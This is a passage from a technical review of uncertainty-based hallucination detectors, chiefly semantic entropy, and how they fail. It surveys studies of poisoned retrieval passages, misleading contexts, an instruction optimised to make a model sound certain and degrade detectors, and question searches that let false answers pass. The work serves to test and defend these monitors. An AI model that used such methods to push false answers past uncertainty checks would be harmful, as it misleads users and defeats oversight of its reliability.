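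The results for the other detectors are more informative, because Tan and colleagues did not use those detectors' scores to select the errors. All of them did worse on these errors, including the classifiers with access to the model's internal states, although these classifiers stayed well above chance. Self-consistent errors also seem to be specific to a model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one, so Tan and colleagues added a classifier that uses a second model's internal states.

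### Loss of variety after alignment training

Developers usually turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example answers and then training it on human or automated preferences between answers. This training can reduce the variety of the model's samples, an effect known as response homogenization. Liu (2026), an independent researcher, measured the effect in the preprint *The Alignment Tax*, using 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

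Liu sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3-14B, each up to 40 tokens long, at a temperature of 1. A clustering method that merged answers with enough overlap in spelling, measured by shared pairs of characters, put all ten in one cluster for 40% of the questions. A method that compared embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, did so for 79%.

On single-cluster questions, every semantic entropy score is zero, so every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie and AUROC is 0.5 regardless of the model or its error rate. Extra samples help little. With the spelling method, the single-cluster rate was 46% for three samples and 40% for both seven and ten. Higher temperatures reduced the rate but didn't eliminate the problem. In a test of 50 questions with five samples each, the rate fell from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5.

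Token entropy, the average uncertainty over the next token within one greedy answer, can still vary when the sampled answers all agree. Its AUROC was 0.603 on the single-cluster questions in the spelling analysis. Over all 790 questions it was 0.599, which is better than the 0.548 for semantic entropy using the same clusters but still weak. On GSM8K, token entropy reached 0.724, while counting the tokens in the response reached 0.849.

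The 40% and 79% figures should not be applied to a semantic entropy detector that clusters with an entailment model. On the first 200 questions, the spelling method put all the answers in one cluster for 28.5% of questions, while three entailment models did so for 6% to 9%. Semantic entropy with those entailment models still had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.51, with confidence intervals of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Ties cannot be the main reason, because more than 90% of questions had several clusters. Liu observes that the entailment models separated answers that made the same point with different supporting details. If so, much of the measured entropy came from those details and had little to do with whether the answer was right.

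On 50 questions, raising the length limit from 40 tokens to 100 and then 200 lowered the single-cluster rate under the spelling method from 32% to 10% and then 8%. A short limit may cut answers off before they diverge. Clustering with two different embedding models gave single clusters for 78% and 92% of 50 questions answered by Mistral-7B, but the cluster counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Liu takes the two high rates as independent confirmation. The lack of agreement is a concern for a detector, which has to judge individual questions, although a correlation is hard to detect when nearly every question has one cluster.

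Liu also compared models before and after each stage of alignment training, using 200 questions and the spelling method. Each cell gives the single-cluster rate, followed by the average number of clusters among ten answers.

| Model family | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0%; 9.26 | no public version | 28.5%; 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B to Zephyr | 0.0%; 9.28 | 1.5%; 8.63 | 4.0%; 8.01 |
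| Llama-3.1-8B to Tulu 3 | 0.0%; 9.46 | 0.0%; 9.02 | 0.5%; 9.31 |

The effect is large in Qwen and small in the other two families. Liu names direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, as the main cause, but the evidence for this is thin. In the Zephyr family, the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is an increase from three questions to eight, and fine-tuning reduced the number of clusters about as much as DPO did. In the Tulu family, the number of clusters rose during the last stage, which combined DPO with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The results support the more modest claim that alignment training can greatly reduce variety, by an amount that depends on the training recipe.

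Measurements of the Zephyr models don't support the further claim that preference training removes variety between answers while leaving much of the uncertainty within each answer. Average token entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after fine-tuning and 0.776 after DPO, leaving 66% of it. Average semantic entropy fell proportionally less, from 2.170 to 1.897 nats, leaving 87%. The explanation may still be right for Qwen, where variety did collapse.

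The cluster counts also don't show that a base model would be easier to monitor. With more than nine clusters in ten answers, nearly every question looks uncertain, including those the model gets right. A single cluster isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that can correctly name the capital of France should do so in all ten answers. Liu recommends distrusting sampling-based scores when more than 5% of questions have a single cluster. Operators would learn more from the share of *wrong* answers that fall in a single cluster, measured on the deployed model with its actual length limit and clustering method.

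### Misconceptions are a hard case

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) also measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA. They drew five answers per question at a temperature of 0.7 and clustered them with an entailment model. Average entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. The maximum for five samples is 1.61 nats, so both averages are close to zero. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is smaller than the standard deviation within either group (0.089 and 0.142). The AUROC was 0.58, and across four models it ranged from 0.55 to 0.60.

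TruthfulQA is unusually hard for any score that measures confidence, because a model that has absorbed a popular misconception can be as sure of it as of a fact. Cho and colleagues also tested a different measure, which asks the model whether an answer is true. With Qwen2-7B, its AUROC was 0.93 to 0.95 on three other question sets but only 0.48 on TruthfulQA. They did not repeat the semantic entropy measurement on those three sets, but the stronger results that Kuhn and colleagues obtained on TriviaQA fit the same pattern. A TruthfulQA figure is therefore a reasonable warning about questions that attract misconceptions, but it does not predict performance on ordinary factual questions well.

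### Errors despite knowing the answer

Confident errors can also have sources other than misconceptions and gaps in training data. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers to questions that a model had already shown it could answer. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking each model every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. A question counted as known if all six answers matched the reference. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was true of 66% of the TriviaQA questions and 31% of those in Natural Questions, another set of factual questions.

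They then asked the known questions under different prompts. Some included instructions to be accurate, some used a hesitant persona, and some resembled ordinary instructions to an assistant. One contained a story, with deliberate typos, about a weak student who only needed to pass a test. The models answered between 3.7% and 13.9% of the known questions incorrectly, and all three made errors even with the ordinary instructions. For example, when instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate, Llama changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

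Simhi and colleagues focus on the errors among these that the model makes with high certainty, and they report a frequency of 9% to 43%. That must be a share of errors rather than of questions, since the models got at most 13.9% of the known questions wrong. They count an answer as certain if its certainty score passes a threshold. That score need not come from sampling, so the range is not a miss rate for semantic entropy.

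The errors also varied by model and prompt. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the sets of known questions that two models got wrong overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.16. For one model under two kinds of prompt, the overlap was 0.29 to 0.47. Even without an attack, rewording a prompt therefore produces some new errors, which is another reason to include the harmless version of each question in a paired test.

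### When the majority is wrong

Self-consistency has the same weakness, and it also returns the repeated error as the system's answer. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers per question from each of two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Taking a majority vote instead of a single answer lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

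Both results can hold because voting pushes accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%. If a model picks the right option 20% of the time and one wrong option 60% of the time, a vote over 64 answers will almost never be right. The question then counts as one that voting harmed, though single answers were usually wrong too. When accuracy is this low, voting will reduce it at least slightly on most questions. The headline percentages therefore mostly reflect how hard the questions were for these models.

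In the group of questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%, which was lower than in Llama's low-agreement group. Wang and colleagues had found, using a much larger model, that accuracy rose with agreement on school mathematics. A builder who uses agreement as a confidence score should check that this holds on questions as hard as the ones the system will receive.

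Bahuguna also tested a rule that drew eight answers, accepted the majority if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise drew 64. The rule used fewer samples than always voting over 64 but was no more accurate. Why agreement failed as a guide remains unexplained. Before the main analysis of 151 questions, Bahuguna registered the prediction that voting would harm at least a third of them. A workshop accepted the original version of the paper.

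A later, unreviewed addition examined token probabilities at the point where the model wrote its final option letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the model usually chose its letter with near certainty, at a median margin of at least 20 nats over the next option. After a long chain of reasoning, the uncertainty may lie in which line of reasoning the model followed, and the probability of the final letter barely reflects that.

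### Separating an attack from the baseline

An attacker who only needs some wrong answer to pass the detector may not have to manipulate anything. They can ask a model many questions, sample each several times, and keep one on which it repeats a false answer. If 2% of the questions qualified, this would take about 50 questions on average. The search is simple with access to the deployed model or a copy of its weights. The low overlap between models suggests that searching on a different model would often turn up questions that don't work on the deployed one. The attacker also cannot choose the false answer this way. A test report should list this as a separate threat because the questions are ordinary, so a filter for suspicious prompts would not catch them.

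For attacks that do change the prompt, the clean run limits how many missed errors can be attributed to the attack. If 120 of 1,000 manipulated questions end with a wrong answer and a score below the threshold, and 50 of those did the same in the clean run, the manipulation can account for at most 70. Some of the 70 may be due to chance, and the second clean run shows roughly how many.

The choice of questions can also hide an attack. Wrong answers on TruthfulQA already have an average entropy close to zero, so a manipulation that removes disagreement has little left to remove and may appear harmless. A test for false certainty needs many wrong answers that the estimator catches without an attack, so a dataset with inconsistent errors, such as TriviaQA, is more suitable. An attack that creates false doubt has the most room to raise the score when the model's answers vary little.

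The same comparison applies after a deployed system shows a false answer with a low uncertainty score. An investigator can rerun the question with the same model and settings but without the suspect passage or instruction. If the model repeats the false answer and the score stays low, somebody may still have tried to interfere, but the low score is not evidence that they succeeded.

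## False certainty from injected context

When a prompt contains a retrieved passage, the sampled answers reflect the model's uncertainty given that passage, rather than its uncertainty from training alone. For a question $q$ and a passage $d$, every sampled answer $s$ comes from the distribution $P(s \mid q, d)$. A passage that makes one answer much more likely therefore does so in every draw, and extra draws give no information about $P(s \mid q)$, the model's distribution without the passage.

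A reliable passage should lower entropy in this way. False certainty arises when the model relies just as heavily on a wrong passage.

### How copying lowers uncertainty

Induction heads are part of the mechanism. These components of a language model find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If a passage contains a full name and the model has just written the first name, an induction head makes the surname more likely.

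In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) tested how these heads affect uncertainty. For CoQA questions that a model had answered correctly with strong induction activity, they replaced the output of the five strongest induction heads with its average value. Next-token entropy rose and the correct answer became less probable, both by more than when they did the same to five random heads. Copying from the passage had therefore made the model more certain.

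They also found an opposite effect. The same heads seem to activate "entropy neurons", units in the last layer that flatten the next-token distribution, much as a higher temperature would. A copied answer may therefore be less certain than copying alone would make it. In the CoQA experiment, the first effect was larger, since removing the heads raised entropy overall.

The passages in that experiment were genuine and the answers were correct. An induction head responds to repeated patterns whether or not the text is true, so a poisoned passage should lower token entropy in the same way, but this is an inference. It is a further inference that lower token entropy would make whole answers agree more often.

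### An illustration with three answers

A simple mixture model shows what partial reliance on a passage does to semantic entropy. Let $p_0(k)$ be the probability of answer $k$ without the passage, and let $a$ be the answer that the passage asserts. In each draw, the model adopts the passage's answer outright with probability $w$ and otherwise answers as before:

$$p_w(k) = (1-w)\,p_0(k) + w\,\mathbf{1}[k = a]$$

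The last term equals $w$ for the passage's answer and zero for the others. Suppose the model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the passage asserts C. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a model that always answered A before it saw the passage. These numbers are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

| $w$ | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) | Entropy if A was certain before (nats) |
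|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 1.06 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

For the uncertain model, entropy first rises because the passage makes an unlikely answer about as likely as the others. It peaks at 1.08 nats when $w$ is about 0.18 and drops below its starting value only when $w$ passes 0.36. But C becomes the most common answer earlier, when $w$ is about 0.23. Between 0.23 and 0.36, the attacker has changed the most common answer but also raised the uncertainty score, which helps the defender.

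For the model that was certain of A, any influence from the passage raises entropy at first. At $w = 0.9$ its entropy is 0.33 nats, the same as at $w = 0.1$, but the model now usually gives the wrong answer. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for uncertainty in RAG, points out more generally that entropy stays the same when probabilities are swapped among the answers, even if accuracy changes completely.

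With a threshold of 0.5 nats, the false answer passes in both cases once $w$ exceeds roughly 0.8. The uncertain model started at 1.03 nats, so without the passage the detector would have withheld its answer, and the user now sees a wrong answer instead of none. For the certain model, the wrong answer replaces a correct one that was already passing.

These are entropies of the underlying distribution, which a detector can only estimate from a sample. When C has a probability of 0.92, all ten draws are C about 43% of the time, and the estimated entropy is then zero. This simple model also leaves out some real behaviour. A language model given a passage that contradicts its training may hedge, mention both answers or decline to answer, and each of these responses can form its own cluster.

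### Agreement under deliberate poisoning

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement of this effect in *When Context Bites*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 2Wiki, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each question. In the poisoned version, they replaced two of the passages with ones generated by PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack that designs text both to be retrieved for a chosen question and to produce a chosen wrong answer. They ran the model ten times on each version.

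The poisoned runs had a higher average token probability than the clean ones, and it varied less from case to case. The ten answers were also more alike, with higher cosine similarity and lower divergence. Cosine similarity compares two texts as lists of numbers and is higher when the lists point in the same direction. The false passages had this effect even though three genuine passages were still in the prompt. Ren and colleagues call the result "blind confidence". They also found that the model's attention concentrated on the poisoned passages, and they used this pattern to build a detector.

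This measures agreement between samples under attack, which makes it the best available evidence for false certainty in a text RAG system, but it does not measure semantic entropy. Answers that copy their phrasing from the same passage can become more similar in wording without any change in the number of semantic clusters. Answers that name different years can also have high cosine similarity. Semantic entropy likely falls, especially for short answers, but confirming this would require clustering the answers.

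Higher average similarity doesn't establish Ren and colleagues' conclusion that the attack forces all sampled answers to converge on the attacker's target. Answers to some questions may have stayed mixed, and a detector could still catch the attack on those questions.

The comparison also doesn't test true passages that state the answer as directly as the poisoned ones do. Questions in 2Wiki need several facts, and five ordinary search results may not state the answer anywhere, while a poisoned passage states a false answer plainly. Part of the gain in agreement may therefore come from having any explicit answer in the prompt, true or false, but the comparison can't show how much without that test.

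A second experiment with PoisonedRAG-style passages seems at first to measure semantic entropy itself. Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026), in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, replaced one of five passages with a false one and collected 1,000 wrong answers from each of three question sets. They gave each passage an influence score,

$$\mathrm{IS}_i = H_S(Y \mid X_1, \dots, X_5) - H_S(Y \mid X_i),$$

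where $Y$ is the model's answer, $X_i$ is passage $i$, and $H_S$ is their estimate of semantic entropy. The poisoned passage had the highest influence score in 86% of cases, where guessing would give 20%.

The first term is the same for all five passages of a question, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The passage with the highest influence is the one that gives the lowest $H_S$ when it is the only passage in the prompt. On this reading, the result would mean that the false passage, on its own, made answers more consistent than any of the four genuine passages did.

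Their formula for $H_S$ makes that reading unreliable. It takes the cosine similarities between the answers, divides each by their total, and calculates an entropy-like sum from these shares, without clustering the answers. Dividing by the total removes the overall level of similarity, so ten identical answers get the same value as ten answers that are all equally unlike one another. The printed formula also has no minus sign, and restoring the usual one would reverse the ranking. The 86% shows that the score can locate a poisoned passage after a successful attack, but it is weak evidence about how much the answers agree. Gerami and colleagues expected the poisoned passage to make the model less confident when all five passages were present, which is the opposite of what Ren and colleagues observed.

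### Wrong answers with confident tokens

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, asked three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters the same questions with no context, with correct context and with misleading context. The questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions each draw on two Wikipedia articles. To create the misleading context, they had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible errors. They sampled 15 answers per question in each condition, and GPT-4.1 mini graded every answer.

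Without context, the share of correct answers varied widely from question to question. With correct context it was close to 1 for most questions, and with misleading context it was close to 0, so the misleading passage affected nearly all the sampled answers. However, a share close to 0 doesn't show that the answers agreed. Fifteen copies of one wrong answer and fifteen different wrong answers would both have a correct share of 0, but their discrete semantic entropies would be 0 and 2.71 nats. A rewritten passage usually points to one error, so the answers are more likely to have agreed than to have differed. The 15 answers were enough to compute semantic entropy directly, but Zhou and colleagues measured uncertainty from the model's token scores.

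They used the $K$ highest logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. With $a_k$ for the $k$-th highest logit, epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty due to lack of knowledge) is

$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}$$

They calculated this for each token and averaged the lowest values in the answer, which come from the tokens the model was most sure of. They then selected questions that a model answered correctly in over 60% of draws without context but under 40% with misleading context. On these questions, the misleading context lowered uncertainty for Qwen2.5-7B and more clearly for Gemma3-12B, so the contradiction did not make these two models less certain. For the third model, Fanar1-9b, the average changed little, but the values became more concentrated.

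This supports the idea of false certainty, but its implications for sampling are limited. EU can fall without any change in the sampled answers, because adding the same amount to every logit changes EU but not the token probabilities. The comparison also favours strong effects because it leaves out questions where only about half the sampled answers followed the passage. In the mixture model, these are the questions with high entropy.

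Nguyen and colleagues measured uncertainty by the size of a prediction set. They turned eight datasets into multiple-choice questions. For each question, several RAG systems produced a set of options large enough to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, so a small set means high certainty. More accurate systems usually had smaller sets, but this pattern did not hold when the retrieved text was noisy. They also report that retrieving more passages and including confidence cues could make confident errors worse. The noise was irrelevant text rather than an attack, and the method does not sample several answers to the same question.

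### How often the false passage wins

Other experiments measure whether a false passage changes the answer, but not uncertainty. They help estimate how often an attack produces a wrong answer, which is a precondition for false certainty on questions the model otherwise answers correctly.

The most controlled of them is *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 959 multiple-choice questions has five options, including one for insufficient information, and comes with three short contexts. A question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. The gold context gives the correct figure, the false context gives the 2016 figure as if it applied to 2015, and the out-of-scope context correctly gives the 2016 figure for 2016. The false and out-of-scope contexts point to the same wrong option, so their effects are directly comparable.

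They tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and looked only at questions that each model answered correctly without context. The table shows how often the models then switched to the wrong option, averaged over the six.

| Context in the prompt | False context | True but out-of-scope context |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading context alone | 75.4% | 29.3% |
| With gold context, both orders averaged | 21.0% | 0.9% |
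| Gold context first | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Misleading context first | 38.1% | 1.4% |

A single false sentence therefore overrode a correct answer in three cases out of four. Among the Qwen3 models, the rate increased with size, from 63.7% at 8 billion parameters to 85.4% at 32 billion. The larger model also answered more questions correctly initially, so the two rates describe different sets of questions.

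These percentages cannot be converted into entropies. The models answered by greedy decoding, so each question contributed only the option with the highest probability. With five options, that probability could be 0.35, in which case ten sampled answers would vary, or 0.99, in which case they would agree. If the models adopted the false answer in 75% of draws on every question, greedy decoding would show a switch on 100% of the questions. The figures do show that the false option overtook the right one on most questions, but in the mixture model this happens well before entropy becomes low. A repeat of the experiment could measure entropy by recording the probabilities of all five options, which would take little extra work.

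The order effect matters for repeated sampling because a normal RAG system keeps the passages in the same order for every draw. If a false passage determines the answer because it comes first, it can do so in every draw, and the sample won't show that the opposite order would have given a different answer. For a question whose answer always changed with the order, ten draws split evenly between the two orders would give five of each answer, with an entropy of 0.69 nats instead of 0. Nobody seems to have tested this on the MisleadQA questions. The contexts came after the question in the prompt, so the first context's advantage could come from being first or from being nearest to the question.

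Out-of-scope passages contain no false statements, so a defence that checks each passage for truth would let them through. Ordinary search can also return them by accident, such as when a question about one year brings up a report on another. A true passage on a closely related subject is a poor choice for the harmless version in a paired test, because such passages changed 29.3% of answers here.

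Wang, Chu and colleagues also instructed the models to use only applicable context and to abstain if it was missing or conflicting. With both false and gold context present, abstention rose from 1.7% to 44.5%. When models abstain that often, a sampling-based estimator depends heavily on its separate rule for refusals. With only the false context present, the instruction offered almost no protection, and the models still chose the wrong option 69.4% of the time because the false statement appeared to apply.

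A smaller study, *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026), shows why the clean version of a test matters. It tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 TruthfulQA questions. Each question came with three passages, of which none, one, two or all were false. The table gives the share of questions that a model had answered correctly without passages and then got wrong with them.

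| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

With three false passages, GPT-4o failed on 56.8% of the 74 questions it had previously answered correctly. It also failed on 37.8% with three unaltered Wikipedia passages, so falsehood accounts for about 19 percentage points, or 14 questions. Yigit-Sert selected the Wikipedia passages automatically, and some may not have contained the answer.

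The study also measures "confidence inflation", the increase in how assertive wrong answers sound when the model is given false passages. Yigit-Sert rated the tone of each answer by hand, from 0 for hedged to 2 for assertive. Wrong answers scored on average 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with clean ones. Since the scale stops at 2, wrong answers with clean passages must have averaged 0.4 or less. These were mostly hedged answers, which counted as wrong if they failed to state the right fact, while the wrong answers with false passages were mostly assertive. Confidence inflation describes how answers read to a user. It doesn't show whether repeated answers agree, because a model can firmly assert something different each time.

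### Contradiction that raises uncertainty

However, Amara, Klein and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Context Matters in VQA & Reasoning* that contradictory context usually raised semantic entropy in models that take both images and text. They used the standard form of the measure, drawing ten samples at a temperature of 0.9 and clustering them with DeBERTa. They tested the models on 100 yes-or-no questions that can be answered only from a picture, each paired with a supporting text and a contradictory one. One question asked whether the water in a picture was hot. The picture showed boiling water, and the contradictory text described glass pitchers of ice-cold beer.

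Contradictory text sharply reduced the accuracy of three 7-billion-parameter LLaVA models, in one case to about the level without a picture. It also significantly raised the entropy of their answers. To see whether the errors had become easier to catch, Amara and colleagues calculated AUGRC, the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted, averaged over every possible acceptance rate. AUGRC was low with contradictory text. More errors would normally raise it, so semantic entropy seems to have separated wrong answers from correct ones better than it did without the contradiction.

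The fourth model, the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma, behaved differently. Its entropy fell when a picture and text were added, whatever the text was about, and it had the worst AUGRC of the four. It also lost the least accuracy under contradiction, so it would have looked like the safest choice on accuracy alone. Low entropy in this model accompanied both overconfidence and resistance to the misleading text.

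The LLaVA results resemble the middle rows of the mixture table. The injected text was weak because it never stated an answer, while the picture contained the correct answer and was present in every draw. A poisoned passage in a text system states its answer outright, and often the only thing opposing it is what the model learned in training, so these results don't establish that a text RAG system will show the same helpful uncertainty. The experiment also used few questions, and all four models are old by current standards.

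*Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reports a related pattern in text. Across 2,000 RAG answers, total token entropy had a correlation of 0.85 with the hallucination rate. In the lowest entropy range, 94% of answers were factually grounded, while in the highest, 72% were hallucinations. A manual check of 100 high-entropy failures traced 67 to a top-ranked passage that was related to the question but factually contradictory.

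Contradictory retrieval can therefore show up as uncertainty. But the manual check covered only high-entropy failures, so it couldn't find contradictory passages that had produced confident errors. Those would be among the remaining 6% of low-entropy answers. The passages also came from ordinary retrieval errors, and an attacker would write theirs more carefully.

*Accommodate Knowledge Conflicts in Retrieval-augmented LLMs* (2025) gives a similar theoretical account, describing conflict between a model's memory and a passage in terms of conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the output once the question and the retrieved text are fixed. A model choosing between two sources may become less certain. The mixture model also predicts this, as long as neither source dominates. Once the answers follow the passage almost every time, the conflict still exists but can't be seen in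 the sampled answers.

### Whether "correct" means true or supported

Semantic entropy may have little ability to detect errors in a RAG system even before an attack. Kuleshova and colleagues tested it on long answers to questions from MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries, with retrieved text in the prompt. Its AUROC was 0.60 for Mistral-7B and 0.53 for Llama-2-7B, where 0.5 is chance. A score based on the probability of a single answer reached 0.75 and 0.69, respectively.

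The labels in that benchmark separate hallucinated answers from answers grounded in the retrieved text. These labels suit a system whose documents are trustworthy, but if a passage is poisoned, an answer that faithfully repeats its false claim counts as grounded, and a detector that assigns the answer low uncertainty is scored as correct. Anyone who evaluates a detector under injection therefore has to grade answers against an independent source of truth, and should check which kind of label was used to compute any published AUROC for RAG.

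The tester should also record which wrong answer the model gave. If the passage's answer makes up a share $p_a$ of the draws without the passage and $f_a$ with it, the mixture model gives an estimate of the passage's influence:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{f_a - p_a}{1 - p_a}$$

Shares of 0.2 and 0.92 give 0.9, as in the last row of the table. With ten draws, the estimate for one question is rough, but the distribution over a few hundred questions is informative. If most values lie between 0.2 and 0.7, the passages are changing answers but leaving disagreement that the detector can still use. If they cluster above 0.8, most wrong answers will pass a threshold of 0.5 nats, and collecting more samples will not help.

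## False certainty from instructions and question wording

An attacker can influence every draw without a poisoned passage by changing the instructions or the question, which all the draws share. The effect depends largely on whether the change points to an answer, as a hint does when a user writes that they think the answer is Rome. Telling the model to sound sure doesn't point to an answer, and neither does rewording the question while keeping its meaning. With rewording, however, the attacker picks a version that the model happens to answer wrongly.

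| Change to the prompt | Token probabilities | Wording of the answers | Semantic clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to sound sure | Rise for assertive phrases | Fewer hedges | May stay the same |
| Hint at an answer | Rise for the hinted answer | May echo the hint | Move towards the hinted answer |
| Rewording that elicits an error | Rise for one wrong answer | Little change in tone | Move towards that answer, perhaps only partly |

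These are expectations based on how the scores work. The experiments below test parts of them, but only one measured semantic entropy under a changed prompt and described the result separately.

### Sounding sure without agreeing

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) separates how sure an answer sounds from how much its meaning varies across samples, and attributes overconfident hallucinations to a mismatch between the two. Entropy splits in the same way. Let $C$ be the meaning of a sampled answer and $W$ its exact wording. Then

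$$H(C, W \mid x) = H(C \mid x) + H(W \mid C, x)$$

The left side is the entropy over whole strings, and semantic entropy is the first term on the right. Suppose a model answers "Rome" in 60% of draws and "Milan" in 40%, and adds a hedge to half of the draws for each answer. The string entropy is 1.37 nats and the semantic entropy is 0.67. If an instruction removes every hedge, the string entropy falls to 0.67 and the semantic entropy doesn't change. The user now reads a firm answer, but the detector can still measure the same disagreement between draws.

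Assertive phrasing may still change the score in versions of semantic entropy that use token probabilities. The 2023 formula averages $-\ln P(C_k \mid x)$ over the clusters, and some implementations may not rescale the cluster probabilities to total one. If five answers split 3–2 between two clusters and each has a length-normalised probability of 0.2, the clusters have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the score is 0.71. If assertive phrasing is more predictable and raises each answer's probability to 0.3, the score falls to 0.31, although no answer has changed cluster. Rescaling would keep the score at 0.71, and discrete semantic entropy would stay at 0.67 because it only counts answers.

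Real instructions are rarely neutral, and one that discourages hesitation may turn refusals into guesses. If six of ten answers were refusals, the rule Farquhar and colleagues used would set uncertainty to its maximum. If the model guesses instead, the score depends on whether the guesses agree. An instruction to answer directly may also shorten the answers. Liu found that entailment models separate answers that differ in supporting details, so leaving the details out could lower entropy without changing the main claim. Both effects are plausible, but a tester would have to measure them.

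### A confidence-boosting instruction

Bakman and colleagues tested such an instruction on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, using 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and GSM8K. They compared each uncertainty method's PRR under an ordinary prompt with its PRR after they added earlier chat, typing errors or the instruction. They ran every experiment with five different random seeds, and for methods that require repeated answers, they sampled five per question.

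The earlier chat consisted of three questions from the same dataset or a different one, such as mathematics before trivia, along with the model's own sampled responses. Each typing error replaced, swapped, deleted or inserted one random character. Neither change hurt most methods much, but earlier chat harmed a score computed from the model's attention patterns.

The instruction for Llama was a short text telling it to be confident and answer directly. For GPT-4o-mini, a language model revised this text over 15 rounds. In each round it received the previous attempts, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, and the performance of three uncertainty scores on 150 TriviaQA training questions. One score was the average log-probability of the tokens in a single answer. The other two, kernel language entropy and eccentricity, measured agreement between answers. Eccentricity measures how far the answers lie from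 their common centre in a similarity graph. The search was meant to worsen the scores' performance without changing accuracy, but individual answers could still change. The winning text told the model to present every answer as beyond dispute, whether or not it was accurate.

The instruction lowered PRR across several datasets, and on GPT-4o-mini it particularly affected methods based on token probabilities. Methods based on agreement between outputs were less affected, even though two of the three scores that guided the search were of this kind. However, a 15-round search is a weak attack, so this is limited evidence that these methods resist manipulation.

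Bakman and colleagues class semantic entropy as a probability-based method because their version weights clusters by token probability, so this result is not evidence in its favor. Their agreement group consists of kernel language entropy, eccentricity and similar scores. They chart each method's PRR but do not discuss semantic entropy separately. They did not test discrete semantic entropy, which ignores token probabilities and might behave more like the agreement group.

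PRR falls when the scores rank right and wrong answers less well, which could happen because wrong answers look more certain or because right ones look less certain. A fall therefore doesn't establish false certainty. PRR also ignores uniform shifts in the scores, so the better result for agreement methods doesn't show that their thresholds would still work.

The experiment also lacked a neutral instruction of similar length, so the demand for confidence may not explain the whole fall. Both models date from 2024, and no search targeted semantic entropy alone. A builder can fill much of this gap by running the deployed model with the ordinary prompt, a neutral instruction and a confidence instruction, then scoring the answers with both discrete and weighted semantic entropy.

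### Framing that makes known answers wrong

An instruction or story can also change a model's answers without suggesting a particular one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured semantic entropy in this situation. They selected known questions with the same six-answer test as in *HACK*, then asked them again after either the weak-student story or an introduction that sounded like a child asking for help with a school project.

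They then checked how many of the resulting errors looked certain. For each certainty measure, they set the threshold that minimised the total of wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In the main results, for two Mistral models, between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain, whether certainty was measured by semantic entropy, the probability of the first answer token, or the gap between the two most likely tokens. Llama and Gemma models gave similar results.

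These cases closely match the definition of false certainty, because the model had repeatedly given the right answer and then, under the new framing, gave a wrong one that the detector would accept. But they are a small share of all questions. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues found that the weak-student story produced errors on 4.2% to 13.9% of known questions. If 10% to 40% of those errors looked certain, the attack would succeed on 0.4% to 5.6% of known questions. This estimate is rough because the two papers filtered their errors differently.

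The story itself may cause few of the errors. In *HACK*, models given ordinary assistant instructions made errors on 3.7% to 10.6% of known questions, and the story added at most 3.3 percentage points for any one model and dataset. Some of the errors may come from having fewer examples. The model saw three example questions with answers when the researchers checked its knowledge, but only one afterwards, even with the ordinary instructions.

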